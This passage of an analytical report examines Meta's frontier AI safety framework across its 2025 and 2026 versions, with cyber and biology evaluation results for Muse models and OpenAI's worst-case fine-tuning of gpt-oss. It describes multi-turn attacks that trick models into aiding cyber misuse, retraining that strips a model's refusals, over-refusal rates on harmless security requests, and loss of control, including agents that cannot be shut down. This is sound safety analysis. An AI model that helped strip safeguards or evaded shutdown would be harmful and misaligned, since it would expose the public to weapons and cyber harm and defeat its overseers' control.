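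Such a company could mistake a confident but useless answer for a dangerous one and restrict the model needlessly. It could also fail to recognise that the model had pieced together something important from public sources, in which case even a written record of the answer could contain secret information.

Governments can help with this problem, and at least one developer had arranged such help before Meta published its framework. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, to assess Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. Anthropic (2025) describes the partnership in *Developing Nuclear Safeguards for AI Through Public-Private Partnership*. Government specialists could judge the models' answers using knowledge that Anthropic's staff did not have. The partners later built a classifier, a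 program that separates conversations with worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones. It was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests.

The partnership shows that a company can make up for its lack of cleared staff by working with the government. It is weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because the agency cannot publish the most sensitive results and even a knowledgeable model cannot supply nuclear materials. A company that relies on such tests must also ask the public to trust findings that nobody outside the government can fully check. It also needs a government willing to help, which a developer in another country may not have.

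Meta acknowledged in a footnote to the April 2026 version that, for certain catastrophic risks, its expert workshops would "necessarily include working with government officials" who have the relevant knowledge. It did not name the risks or say whether it had asked any government to test its models for nuclear knowledge. Meta also considered physical autonomy too poorly understood for a threshold, but it published a sample scenario about drones and suggested a simple first test in a simulator. It offered neither for nuclear and radiological risks, and said only that it would keep consulting experts on "whether and how" to evaluate them.

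## Whether outcomes and scenarios gave a lasting list of risks

Meta defended its short list of dangers partly by arguing that the list would last. In 2025, it wrote that capabilities evolve with the technology, while the outcomes it wanted to prevent "tend to be more enduring". In April 2026, Meta stated this more firmly, calling catastrophic outcomes "more stable and enduring" than the capabilities of any particular model. In the same document, it reworded five of the six outcomes it had published 14 months earlier.

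### The six outcomes in 2025 and 2026

Meta kept all six outcomes. Some of its edits changed what a model would have to do to count as dangerous, and others changed only the wording.

| Outcome | February 2025 | April 2026 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | Automated break-in, from start to finish, at a company network that follows best security practice | A lower barrier or cost for a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Substance: ordinary targets and partial help now count, but serious damage must follow |
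| Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-day flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them | The same for popular software in general, resulting in large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Substance: a damage condition replaces the race against defenders |
| Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through long-running fraud, extortion and scams | Some substance: extortion is new, and a model need not automate a whole scam |
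| CB 1 | Spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill | The same, with "or" in place of "and" | Phrasing in the outcome, substance in its scenarios |
| CB 2 | Spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people | Spread of high-impact biological or chemical weapons to highly skilled people | Substance: chemical weapons are new |
| CB 3 | Development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | Unchanged | None |

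The largest change is in Cyber 1. In the 2025 scenario, the model had to automate an entire operation against a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection. In the new scenario, it only has to contribute substantially to an attack on a target with security typical of its kind, which could be a hospital with old software. This partly addresses Zach Stein-Perlman's objection that the bar for the cyber outcomes was very high. It also covers the partly automated attacks that Jackson and colleagues thought Meta might overlook.

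The new damage condition could raise the threshold again, but Meta did not say how large a "significant" financial loss is. Most successful thefts of a big company's secrets would probably qualify. The text is also inconsistent, because one of the example capabilities for Cyber 1 still refers to break-ins at "hardened" networks.

Meta replaced one of the two scenarios in CB 1, which concerned small groups learning to carry out complex laboratory protocols. The new scenario concerns small groups learning to do more damage with attacks that would otherwise have a low impact. It covers attackers who never master difficult laboratory work, whom Meta largely left out of its 2025 scenarios.

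The change to CB 2 covered a case that Meta's 2025 scenarios left out, in which a model helps experts obtain a high-impact chemical weapon. Those scenarios included chemical weapons only in CB 1.

Meta listed the new thresholds and the addition of loss of control in its change log, but not its changes to the original six outcomes. Readers have to compare the two documents line by line to find those changes.

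### Whether outcomes outlasted capabilities

Meta's claim is comparative, so the fair test is whether its outcomes changed less than the capabilities listed beside them. Cyber 1 supports the claim, because Meta kept the concern about break-ins but replaced the only example capability from 2025, professional-level skill at capture-the-flag challenges, with four others.

In Cyber 2, by contrast, Meta rewrote the outcome but kept, word for word, the example capability of reliably finding and exploiting flaws in complex, real software. Under CB 1, Meta also replaced a scenario but kept graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry on the list beside it.

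Whether an item on Meta's list lasted seems to depend more on how broadly it was worded than on whether it described an outcome or a capability. "Stop criminals from using AI to break into companies" will be a sensible aim for decades, and "find flaws in real software" will remain a worrying ability for just as long. Details such as the fully patched network and the comparison with black-market prices went out of date. But Meta needs such details to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the broad wording that lasts gives staff the least guidance.

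One revision after 14 months is also weak evidence about whether the list will last. Meta wrote both versions and could keep an outcome on the list just by choosing to.

### A baseline that moved with the technology

Read literally, the framework allowed Meta to drop a danger from the 2025 list just as it became real, which was a more serious weakness than dated wording. Meta had said that it might remove outcomes that stopped meeting the criteria. Other companies' AI models are existing tools under the "net new" criterion, so Cyber 2 would have stopped meeting that criterion once any developer released a model that made it possible.

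The price comparison in the cyber scenarios had the same flaw. Suppose criminals charge $100,000 for a break-in before AI can help them, and competition among criminals who use AI then cuts the price to $10,000. If a new model can do the job for $8,000, that is 92 percent below the original price but only 20 percent below the current black-market price, which is hardly "significantly less".

In April 2026, Meta took AI out of the baseline for both the "net new" criterion and the cyber scenarios, which now compare a model's cost and speed with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". This makes them more durable, because progress by Meta's rivals no longer makes Meta's models look safer. But nobody can observe what a cyberattack would cost in a world without AI, and estimates will become more speculative the longer AI has been in use.

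Meta did not apply the change to uplift studies, in which the control group may still use existing AI models. Such a study could show little uplift from a model that lets people do far more than they could without AI.

### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

Meta also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations: continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and deploy only after safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate or lower |
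| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations: deploy only after safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | Release | Deploy |

Both versions of the framework allow Meta to release a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough, so the new labels are much less permissive than they sound. Under the 2025 version, Meta could already resume work on a critical-risk model once it had adequate safeguards, and it told staff to bring high-risk models down to moderate risk.

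The main practical difference is that, since April 2026, Meta has rated a model before adding safeguards and assessed the remaining risk separately. A model can now keep a high rating while it is on sale, provided Meta is satisfied with its safeguards. The decision to release such a model depends on how well the safeguards work, so testing the safeguards is as important as testing the model.

Some other changes made the policy stricter. Meta removed the procedure that let it add a scenario to the framework mid-project and then move a model from critical to high. It also extended the critical level to some models that pose new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity it cannot estimate.

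The framework is less clear about how firmly Meta would stop work on a critical model. In the table of thresholds, Meta allows development to continue if risks are "within acceptable levels", which leaves it more room for judgement than the accompanying text does. There, Meta requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower and describes the necessary security as "functionally incompatible with continued active development", which amounts to a pause.

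### Telling high from critical

Early readers of the 2025 framework complained that the high and critical levels were hard to tell apart. The complaint was fair because Meta had no figure for where significant uplift ended and enabling a scenario began. If a model raised a small group's success rate at a laboratory task from 5 to 60 percent, one assessor could reasonably conclude that it enabled the task and another that it only gave significant uplift.

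The definitions also left a gap between the critical and high risk levels. A model fit neither level if it could enable a scenario that a rival's model could also enable, because Meta required a critical-risk model to enable a scenario uniquely and defined high-risk models as ones that enable no scenario.

In April 2026, Meta separated high risk from critical risk mainly by when the danger arises. A model is high risk if deploying it could contribute substantially to a threat scenario. It is critical if just continuing to develop it could do so, for instance because someone steals the weights or the model acts on its own inside the company. This closes the gap because a contribution does not have to be unique. It also gives assessors a more concrete question to answer.

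However, the revision only partly answers the complaint. The possibility of theft makes the new line hard to apply, because a model that would help attackers after its release would also help attackers who stole it before then. Whether such a model is high or critical risk depends on how likely a theft is, and Meta did not say how likely it would have to be for the model to count as critical. In cybersecurity, Meta gave examples of test results that would make a model high risk but none for critical. It also kept the old "uniquely enable" test as a second way for a model to be rated critical.

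### How a cyber scenario became a test

In 2025, Meta said it could not set a fixed number for deciding when a model needed a closer look. By April 2026 it had set one for cybersecurity. Staff give a model "simple" capture-the-flag challenges, each with a single target, minimal defences and a solution that takes a few steps. They measure "pass@10", the probability that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model reaches 75 percent in any category of challenge, such as cryptography or web security, staff give it harder tests. Meta treats the model as high risk and does not deploy it until it has completed them.

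The rule is stricter than it looks, because a model can pass with a low success rate on each attempt. A model with a 13 percent chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has about a 25 percent chance of failing ten times in a row (0.87 to the power of 10), so it has about a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Meta wanted a first test that would miss few dangerous models, and ten attempts are realistic for an attacker who can easily keep trying.

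The harder tests are closer to the scenarios. For Cyber 1, a model would be high risk if it completed at least one attack on a realistic company-sized network, again within ten attempts, without setting off standard alarms. For Cyber 2, it would be high risk if it produced working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. Meta described the standard as "reliable and consistent success", but a model that succeeds once in ten attempts is not reliable or consistent.

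The first test, a set of 40 professional-level challenges called Cybench, stopped being useful for telling models apart almost immediately. Muse Spark, which Meta released in the same month as the rule, scored 79 percent within ten attempts, so it must have reached 75 percent in at least one category. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 97 percent. Meta acknowledged that leading models had "effectively saturated" Cybench and that it now used the test only to decide whether to run the harder ones. This supports Meta's argument that tests of particular skills become outdated quickly. But an outcome-based policy still depends on such tests, so it needs new ones just as often as a capability-based policy does.

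### Cyber results for the Muse models

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* gives results for both models. The figures below describe what the models could do before Meta added safeguards.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench challenges, one attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Cybench challenges, ten attempts | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Reproducing known flaws in real open-source software (CyberGym), one attempt | 43.5% | 59.0% |
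| Single attack skills (Irregular's atomic tasks), one attempt | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Whole attacks across several machines (CyScenarioBench) | 0 of 10 scenarios | 1 of 10 scenarios |

Muse Spark 1.1 improved at almost everything except evading detection, where its score stayed flat. On CyScenarioBench, the test closest to Cyber 1, it gained a first foothold in six of the ten scenarios, compared with three for its predecessor. In four scenarios, it reached the stage of moving between machines or a later stage. It completed one scenario, in one of 20 attempts.

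That single success shows how close the model was to Meta's threshold. If testers had picked ten of the 20 attempts at random, they would have had an even chance of including it. Meta concluded that it could not rule out a high rating for the model without safeguards, so it adopted that rating as a precaution.

Irregular, the firm that developed CyScenarioBench, was less concerned than Meta and judged that Muse Spark 1.1 "does not materially alter the cyber threat landscape". *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the firm's report, describes a model that helps highly skilled attackers with complex tasks but often loses track of what it is doing during a long operation. This judgment is compatible with Meta's, because Meta rated what the model could contribute to an attack, while Irregular assessed its effect on cybercrime as a whole. Under the 2025 wording, which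 required complete automation against a very well-defended target, the same results would have been well short of critical.

Such scores also depend on how testers run the model. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the earlier model solved four of the six hardest single-skill tasks at least once. Meta's figures for the same model imply that it solved two of the six in 20 attempts.

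The test for Cyber 3 is the weakest of the three. It used 852 simulated conversations in which a model tries to talk a sceptical victim into an action such as clicking a link. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 5.1 out of 100, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.7. Meta conceded that persuasive conversation is not the main thing that limits fraud today, so a low score is weak evidence about the outcome.

Meta then tested Muse Spark 1.1 with its safeguards in place, including filters outside the model. In one set of tests, an automated attacker had up to ten conversation turns to trick the model into helping with serious cyber misuse.

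| Test (up to ten turns) | Successful attacks, model alone | Successful attacks, with system safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Poly-Guard Bench | 11.2% | 6.9% |
| CyberBench | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| RedCode | 12.0% | 12.0% |

These rates were lower than the rival models' on the first two tests and similar to the best rival's on RedCode. Meta judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower, but the April 2026 version set no numerical minimum for cyber refusals, so outsiders cannot check that judgment against a standard. Meta also relies on monitoring and on measures against persistent abusers, which it did not describe in full because attackers could use the details. It called adaptive attacks on safeguards an open problem for the industry.

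The safeguards also block some legitimate requests. In one test, Muse Spark 1.1 refused 5.7 percent of harmless cybersecurity requests, compared with 11 percent for Muse Spark and between 0.1 and 2.2 percent for three rival models.

### Chemical and biological results

Meta had already rated Muse Spark without safeguards as high risk in this domain, and it gave Muse Spark 1.1 the same rating under CB 1 and CB 2. Meta measured the newer model's capabilities by testing a variant that had not been trained to refuse requests.

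| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting molecular biology | 54.4% | 53.2% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 49.7% | 52.0% |
| Practical knowledge of human pathogens | 55.7% | 61.9% |
| Use of biological design tools (score out of 100) | 39.2 | 55.2 |
| Refusal of dangerous biology requests, with safeguards | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Refusal of chemical weapons requests, with safeguards | 99.4% | 99.8% |

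The largest gain was in the use of biological design tools, which matters more for the skilled attackers in CB 2 and CB 3 than for the novices in CB 1. Meta found that the newer model was more capable overall but introduced no new kind of risk.

Another test, which covered textbook-style knowledge relevant to biological weapons, was no longer informative. Both models scored above 88 percent, while experts had scored about 60 percent on a subset of the questions.

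Meta published example figures for acceptable safeguards in biology but not in cybersecurity. On BioTIER, the set of dangerous biology requests in the table, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent when someone uses common tricks to get round its safeguards. Muse Spark 1.1 refused 96.8 percent of requests that used such tricks.

A minimum refusal rate of 40 percent would give little protection. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried three times would have a 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent, chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. At Muse Spark 1.1's refusal rate of 96.8 percent, the chance would be about 9 percent. This is only a rough comparison, because real attempts are not independent, and a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. Meta did say that it might raise the minimum for more capable models.

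### Whether any model has met the 2025 scenario for Cyber 2

To meet the 2025 scenario for Cyber 2, a model must very quickly or cheaply find and exploit flaws in popular software that would take experts a month or more to find. The most relevant public figures are those Meta collected in July 2026 for the CyberGym and ExploitGym benchmarks.

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model receives a description of a known flaw in real open-source software and has to trigger it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised security model, succeeded on 85.6 percent of them, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 83.1 percent.

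ExploitGym is harder. A model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. The 869 tasks cover flaws in software that includes the Linux kernel and Chrome's JavaScript engine.

| Model | ExploitGym tasks solved, out of 869 | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 293 | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 216 | 2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | 129 | 2 hours |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7 | 4 hours |
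| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 2 hours |

The developers and the benchmark's creators used different software and settings, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, by July the best models could turn a quarter of these flaws into working attacks within two hours. That meets the scenario's speed condition for the exploitation half of the task, and the software involved is popular.

The discovery half is less certain. In both benchmarks, the model is told about the flaw in advance, whereas the scenario requires it to find one that the software's makers don't know about. Neither benchmark includes how long a human team would have needed to find the flaws, so neither can show whether a model has met the one-month condition. A high score could come mostly from flaws that experts would find in a few days.

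The scores therefore do not prove that any developer's model had met the whole scenario, though at least one had probably met most of it. But the scores date from July, and the leading models were already doing so well that it would be unwise to assume the scenario was still out of reach by late 2026. Meta's own model was far behind on exploitation, so Meta faced the situation its 2025 wording was least suited to, in which a rival reaches a dangerous capability first.

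### The renamed framework

When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it described the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework only as "covering the most severe risks". It said the model had met the framework's release thresholds and had received additional safety training because its weights would be public.

Meta did not name any risk domain, outcome or threshold in the announcement, so the announcement doesn't show whether Meta kept the six outcomes after the second change of name or still sorts models into the same three levels.

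## How far planning for open-weight release explains the narrow scope

When Meta wrote the 2025 framework, it intended to keep publishing the weights of its models, including its most advanced ones. That plan may have influenced which dangers Meta listed and how high it set the thresholds, though Meta has never said so. The case for this explanation rests on the wording of the framework's two versions, the timing of Meta's releases and comparisons with other developers.

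### An innocent version and a self-interested one

The innocent explanation is that staff at a company that publishes its model's weights will naturally ask what the most dangerous people who download them could do. They will think of hackers and people who want to build weapons. They are less likely to think of a model that deceives its own developer, because that can happen whether or not the company publishes the weights.

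In the self-interested version of this explanation, a company that plans to publish a model's weights gains more from a short list of risk domains, and from tests that few models fail, than one that keeps its model closed. A company that rates a closed model "high" can add filters, watch for misuse and still sell access. It cannot rely on those measures if it publishes the weights, so a high rating may end the release. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of a high rating in each domain, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one high rating is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, with two domains and 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, with five.

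If planning for open-weight release were the whole explanation, Meta should have listed every serious way to misuse a downloaded model. It left out nuclear weapons, and also persuasion, although extra training can make a small Llama model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of an American government report on open weights, considers two dangers: help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and offensive cyber operations. The similarity to Meta's list suggests that its two domains are a natural choice when considering what people might do with published weights, but NTIA also included nuclear and radiological weapons.

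Meta's later risk ratings count against the self-interested version, in which Meta left out dangers that might stop a release. Loss of control would probably not have blocked any release in 2025, since Meta rated the much newer Muse Spark "moderate or lower" in that domain a year later. Muse Spark did reach "high" before safeguards in chemical and biological risk, which Meta had included from the start. Self-interest could still have played a part if Meta was worried about later models or the cost of running more tests.

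### What Meta's wording suggests

The clearest evidence that the plan influenced the framework is in the 2025 definitions, although they cover types of release rather than risks. Meta listed three ways to make a model available: "closed deployment" inside the company or its products, "limited release" to trusted partners, and "full release" for open research and development. It had no category for a model that outside developers could widely use but not download. In April 2026 Meta listed five types, including separate ones for "closed release" and "open release". In 2025, then, Meta treated wide release to outsiders as open by default.

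Meta's section on benefits is weaker evidence. Meta argued in 2025 that it should reduce significant risks without "eliminating the benefits we hoped to deliver". A company that wants to release its models openly might well write that, but so might any company launching a product. Meta kept the section almost word for word in April 2026, when its newest model was closed.

In the April 2026 version, Meta also wrote that cyber and chemical-biological catastrophes were more likely to come from hostile use of "closed or open-weight deployments", whereas loss of control "may occur with similar probability with any type of deployment", including use inside the company. This fits the idea that people planning a release think first about misuse. But Meta was contrasting misuse by outsiders with a danger that needs no outsiders, and it grouped closed and open models together. If loss of control is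 about as likely with any type of deployment, a plan to publish weights is no reason to ignore it.

In the main text of its 2025 framework, Meta said it would account for software tools that an attacker might add to a model, but did not discuss attackers who retrain the model itself. This omission is hard to reconcile with a framework built around people who download models, because retraining is the main thing they can do with the weights that they can't do through an ordinary chat window. Meta published more specific rules for testing open models only in April 2026, after it had started to close its best ones. It promised that, before an open release, staff would train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do.

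### Marginal risk and the two counterfactual tests

The planned release may have influenced Meta's thresholds more than its list of domains. A common defence of open models relies on marginal risk, meaning the extra harm that results from one particular release:

marginal risk of model A = P(harm if A is released) − P(harm if A is withheld)

If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a second one denies them nothing, while scientists and small companies lose the use of it. This argument is sound as far as it goes, and a developer that ignored it would sometimes give up benefits without improving safety.

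In 2025 Meta made this kind of comparison in both the "net new" criterion and the "uniquely enable" test, and it counted other companies' models as part of what already existed.

An example with two models shows where this reasoning fails. Suppose small groups succeed at a dangerous laboratory procedure 5 percent of the time with textbooks and the internet, and 60 percent of the time with model A. A rival's model B also gives them a 60 percent success rate, and using both models doesn't raise it further.

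| What attackers already have | Success rate if A is withheld | Success rate if A is released | Marginal effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Model B, already open | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The same figures apply to B when A is already open. Suppose both companies plan to publish in the same week and each expects the other to go ahead. Each can reason that its model is not unique, so neither model reaches the critical threshold. An uplift study that gave the control group the rival's model would show no uplift either, so both companies could rate their models "moderate" and publish. The success rate would then rise from 5 to 60 percent, even though neither release adds anything once the other is out.

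A stricter reading avoids part of the problem. Meta's control groups were to use "existing" AI models, which arguably excludes a rival's model until the rival releases it. The first model released would then be critical and the second would not, so each company would have a reason to wait for another to release first.

How much A adds also depends on whether B is open. If B's developer blocks suspicious users, attackers may get little from B, and an open A could add nearly the full 55 points despite having the same abilities. Meta did not make this distinction in its 2025 definition of uplift.

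The changes of April 2026 lead to a different result for A once B is open:

| Question about model A | 2025 framework | April 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Is the outcome still "net new"? | Perhaps not, because B is an existing tool | Yes, because the comparison excludes general-purpose AI |
| Does A reach the critical threshold? | No, because the scenario would occur without A | Only if continued development is itself dangerous, since A is not unique |
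| Does A reach the high threshold? | No, if A gives little uplift over B | Yes, if A is "a material factor" in the outcome |
| What may the developer do? | Release A | Deploy A only after safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |

The newer test would make B high risk as well, even though attackers could use either model. Marginal comparisons remained in Meta's uplift studies.

Meta's wish to publish weights helps explain why it found marginal comparisons attractive, but these tests would have suited any company behind the leaders. A developer whose rivals have already released better models can nearly always argue that its own is not unique, whether it publishes the weights or sells access. OpenAI keeps its leading models closed, yet it chose its risk categories using criteria very similar to Meta's.

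### Why open weights also call for caution

Publishing weights makes some precautions impossible, which is a reason to test more thoroughly beforehand. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), points out that users of open models can disable external safeguards and fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that there are no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. It proposes a series of tiers in which a developer must demonstrate safety before releasing a model more openly.

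A company cannot correct a mistaken risk rating after it has released a model openly. A careful company would therefore set lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones and check for a wider range of dangers before release.

Open release makes some of the dangers Meta left out more serious. Nobody can switch off every copy of a downloaded agent that misbehaves, and Meta later included the inability to shut a system down in its definition of loss of control. A model's research skill is also a greater concern when the model is open, because users could improve it beyond anything the testers saw. Meta's plan to publish weights therefore gave it good reasons to widen the framework as well as reasons to narrow it.

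### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced the same decision in August 2025, when it published the weights of its two gpt-oss models. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They pointed out that developers often test whether an open model refuses harmful requests, but those tests reveal little about what happens after someone retrains it.

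They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Then they played that part themselves:

1. They rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities remained intact.
2. They trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist biology material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find.
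3. In a separate run, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in cybersecurity.

The first step alone shows how little a refusal test can reveal. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20 percent.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
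| Effect of the harmful training | Substantial gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gain on professional challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3, OpenAI's closed model | One point better on one in-house test, worse on the others; similar on outside tests | Worse on every test |
| Remaining weakness | Below experts at finding errors in protocols | Solved no simulated network attack without hints |

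OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold in both domains, so a retrained gpt-oss that was no better than o3 overall seemed acceptable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions behind the decision, which were whether attackers could train the model up to the High level (absolute risk) and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models (marginal risk). OpenAI answered no to both. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

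OpenAI avoided the problem of the two equally capable models by asking both questions. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could cause risk creep, in which increases that a developer might consider too small to matter add up. For example, if each release raised a novice's chance of success by 3 percentage points, ten releases would raise it from 5 to 35 percent.

The study is a limited measure of the worst case. Its cyber training included no real zero-day flaws, and the researchers used fairly simple software tools. They also did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those already were. The results are also old now, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

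OpenAI tested gpt-oss in much the same two domains Meta had chosen, which supports the innocent version of the explanation. But OpenAI's general policy had a third category, AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues said they skipped it because gpt-oss was not close to the High level and further training was unlikely to change that. OpenAI thus kept its wider policy while planning an open release and gave a reason for the narrower test, as Meta could have done.

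### Meta's changing release policy

If Meta kept the framework narrow because it planned to release its models openly, the scope should have widened when Meta became more cautious about openness and narrowed again when Meta returned to openness.

| Date | Release policy | Domains in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Meta intends to keep releasing models openly | Two |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg becomes more cautious about open release | Two |
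| April 2026 | Muse Spark is closed, and Zuckerberg promises open models later | Three |
| August 2026 | Meta publishes the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model | Three |
| October 2026 | Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark Open and keeps Muse Wonder closed | Not named in the announcement of Muse Spark Open |

The first three rows fit the hypothesis. When Zuckerberg signalled the change in a policy paper, the technology news site The Decoder concluded that Meta did not seem to plan to release its most advanced AI. Meta then launched its first Muse model as a closed product on the same day it announced the wider framework. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would also include new open-source models.

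But the same policy paper suggests another reason for both changes. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". A company that notices this may become both more careful about publishing weights and more interested in loss of control, without either change causing the other. By April 2026, Meta also had new managers and had to consider new laws, so we cannot isolate the effect of any one factor from the timing.

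The later releases count against a strong form of the hypothesis. In August 2026, Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Meta had released Muse Glimmer under a permissive licence. On the same day as the release, Zuckerberg published an essay warning against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI. Meta still rated Glimmer for loss of control as well as for cyber and chemical-biological risk, so it could combine an open release with a wider framework.

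Meta's return to openness was only partial. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The following month it released the weights of the older version 1.2 (PyTorch, 2026, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*). It kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

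In February 2025 Meta planned to publish its most capable models, but by October 2026 it was publishing less capable ones. A wide framework restricts the later policy less, because Meta can apply its strictest thresholds to models it never meant to publish. The events of 2026 therefore do not show what Meta would have done with a wider framework if it had still planned to publish its best model.

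European law gives Meta little reason to prefer open weights for its most powerful models. Kitson and Constantin explain that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

### Safety results for the open models

In the announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta gave no separate results for chemical and biological risk, cybersecurity or loss of control. It wrote only that the model had "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It put the detailed results in a separate model card and promised a full evaluation report. Meta's ratings for two related models give some idea of the risks it had to address.

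| Domain | Muse Spark 1.1 (closed), before safeguards | Muse Glimmer (open) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cybersecurity | High, as a precaution | Moderate or lower, inferred |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower, inferred |

The ratings for Glimmer come from Meta's model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces. Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters and can run on a good personal computer. Meta said Glimmer did not count as "Frontier AI" under the April 2026 version because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark, but assessed it anyway as a precaution.

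For biology and chemistry, Meta compared Glimmer with other open models, including the larger Kimi K3:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens | 52.3% | 59.6% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 37.0% | 48.0% |

Meta concluded from such results that Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". This is a marginal-risk argument, which Meta made four months after it had replaced "uniquely enable" as its main test. Meta also relied on a separate set of tests of the obstacles that real attackers face, on which Glimmer was rated moderate or lower.

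The other two ratings are less well supported. Meta inferred them from Glimmer being broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had received the same ratings. But Meta had assessed Muse Spark for use in its own Meta AI service, where nobody outside the company could retrain it. The inference therefore depends on users being unable to train Glimmer to a dangerous level that the original Muse Spark did not reach. That is plausible for such a small model, but Meta did not report testing whether users could do this.

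Muse Spark Open is a harder case because it is a later version of a model that Meta had treated as high risk before safeguards. If version 1.2 is at least as capable as 1.1, the April 2026 rules would have required Meta to reduce the risk to moderate before release, without relying on outside filters, and to consider attackers who retrain the model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, but OpenAI had removed almost all of gpt-oss's refusals with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding chosen behaviour. PyTorch's release-day announcement of Muse Spark Open offers developers software support for reinforcement learning.

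Meta could have satisfied its framework in several ways. Its full tests might have shown that even a retrained version was not dangerous enough for a high rating, or the new safety training might be unusually hard to undo. The renamed framework could have different thresholds. Meta might also have decided, by the same reasoning as in 2025, that other open models already gave attackers as much help. Meta did not say in the announcement which of these applied.

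### Rival explanations and direct evidence

The main rival explanation is that Meta preferred dangers it could simulate. The table compares how well each explanation accounts for the four omissions. Its verdicts are judgements based on the evidence about each danger.

| Omitted danger | Focus on what downloaders could do | Wish to avoid blocked releases | Lack of established tests |
|---|---|---|---|
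| Loss of control | Good | Weak, since early models would probably have passed | Good |
| AI research automation | Partial, since users could improve an open model | Weak, for the same reason | Partial, since testers can set research tasks |
| Persuasion | Poor | Possible, since small models can be persuasive | Partial, since testers can measure changes of opinion but not a resulting disaster |
| Nuclear weapons | Poor | Weak, since scarce materials would keep ratings low | Good, because the necessary knowledge is secret |

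The lack of established tests explains more of the list than either version of the open-release hypothesis, and Meta's own plausibility criterion also supports this explanation. A third possibility is that Meta doubted that AI systems would escape human control, in which case it would have produced much the same list whether or not it planned to release the weights.

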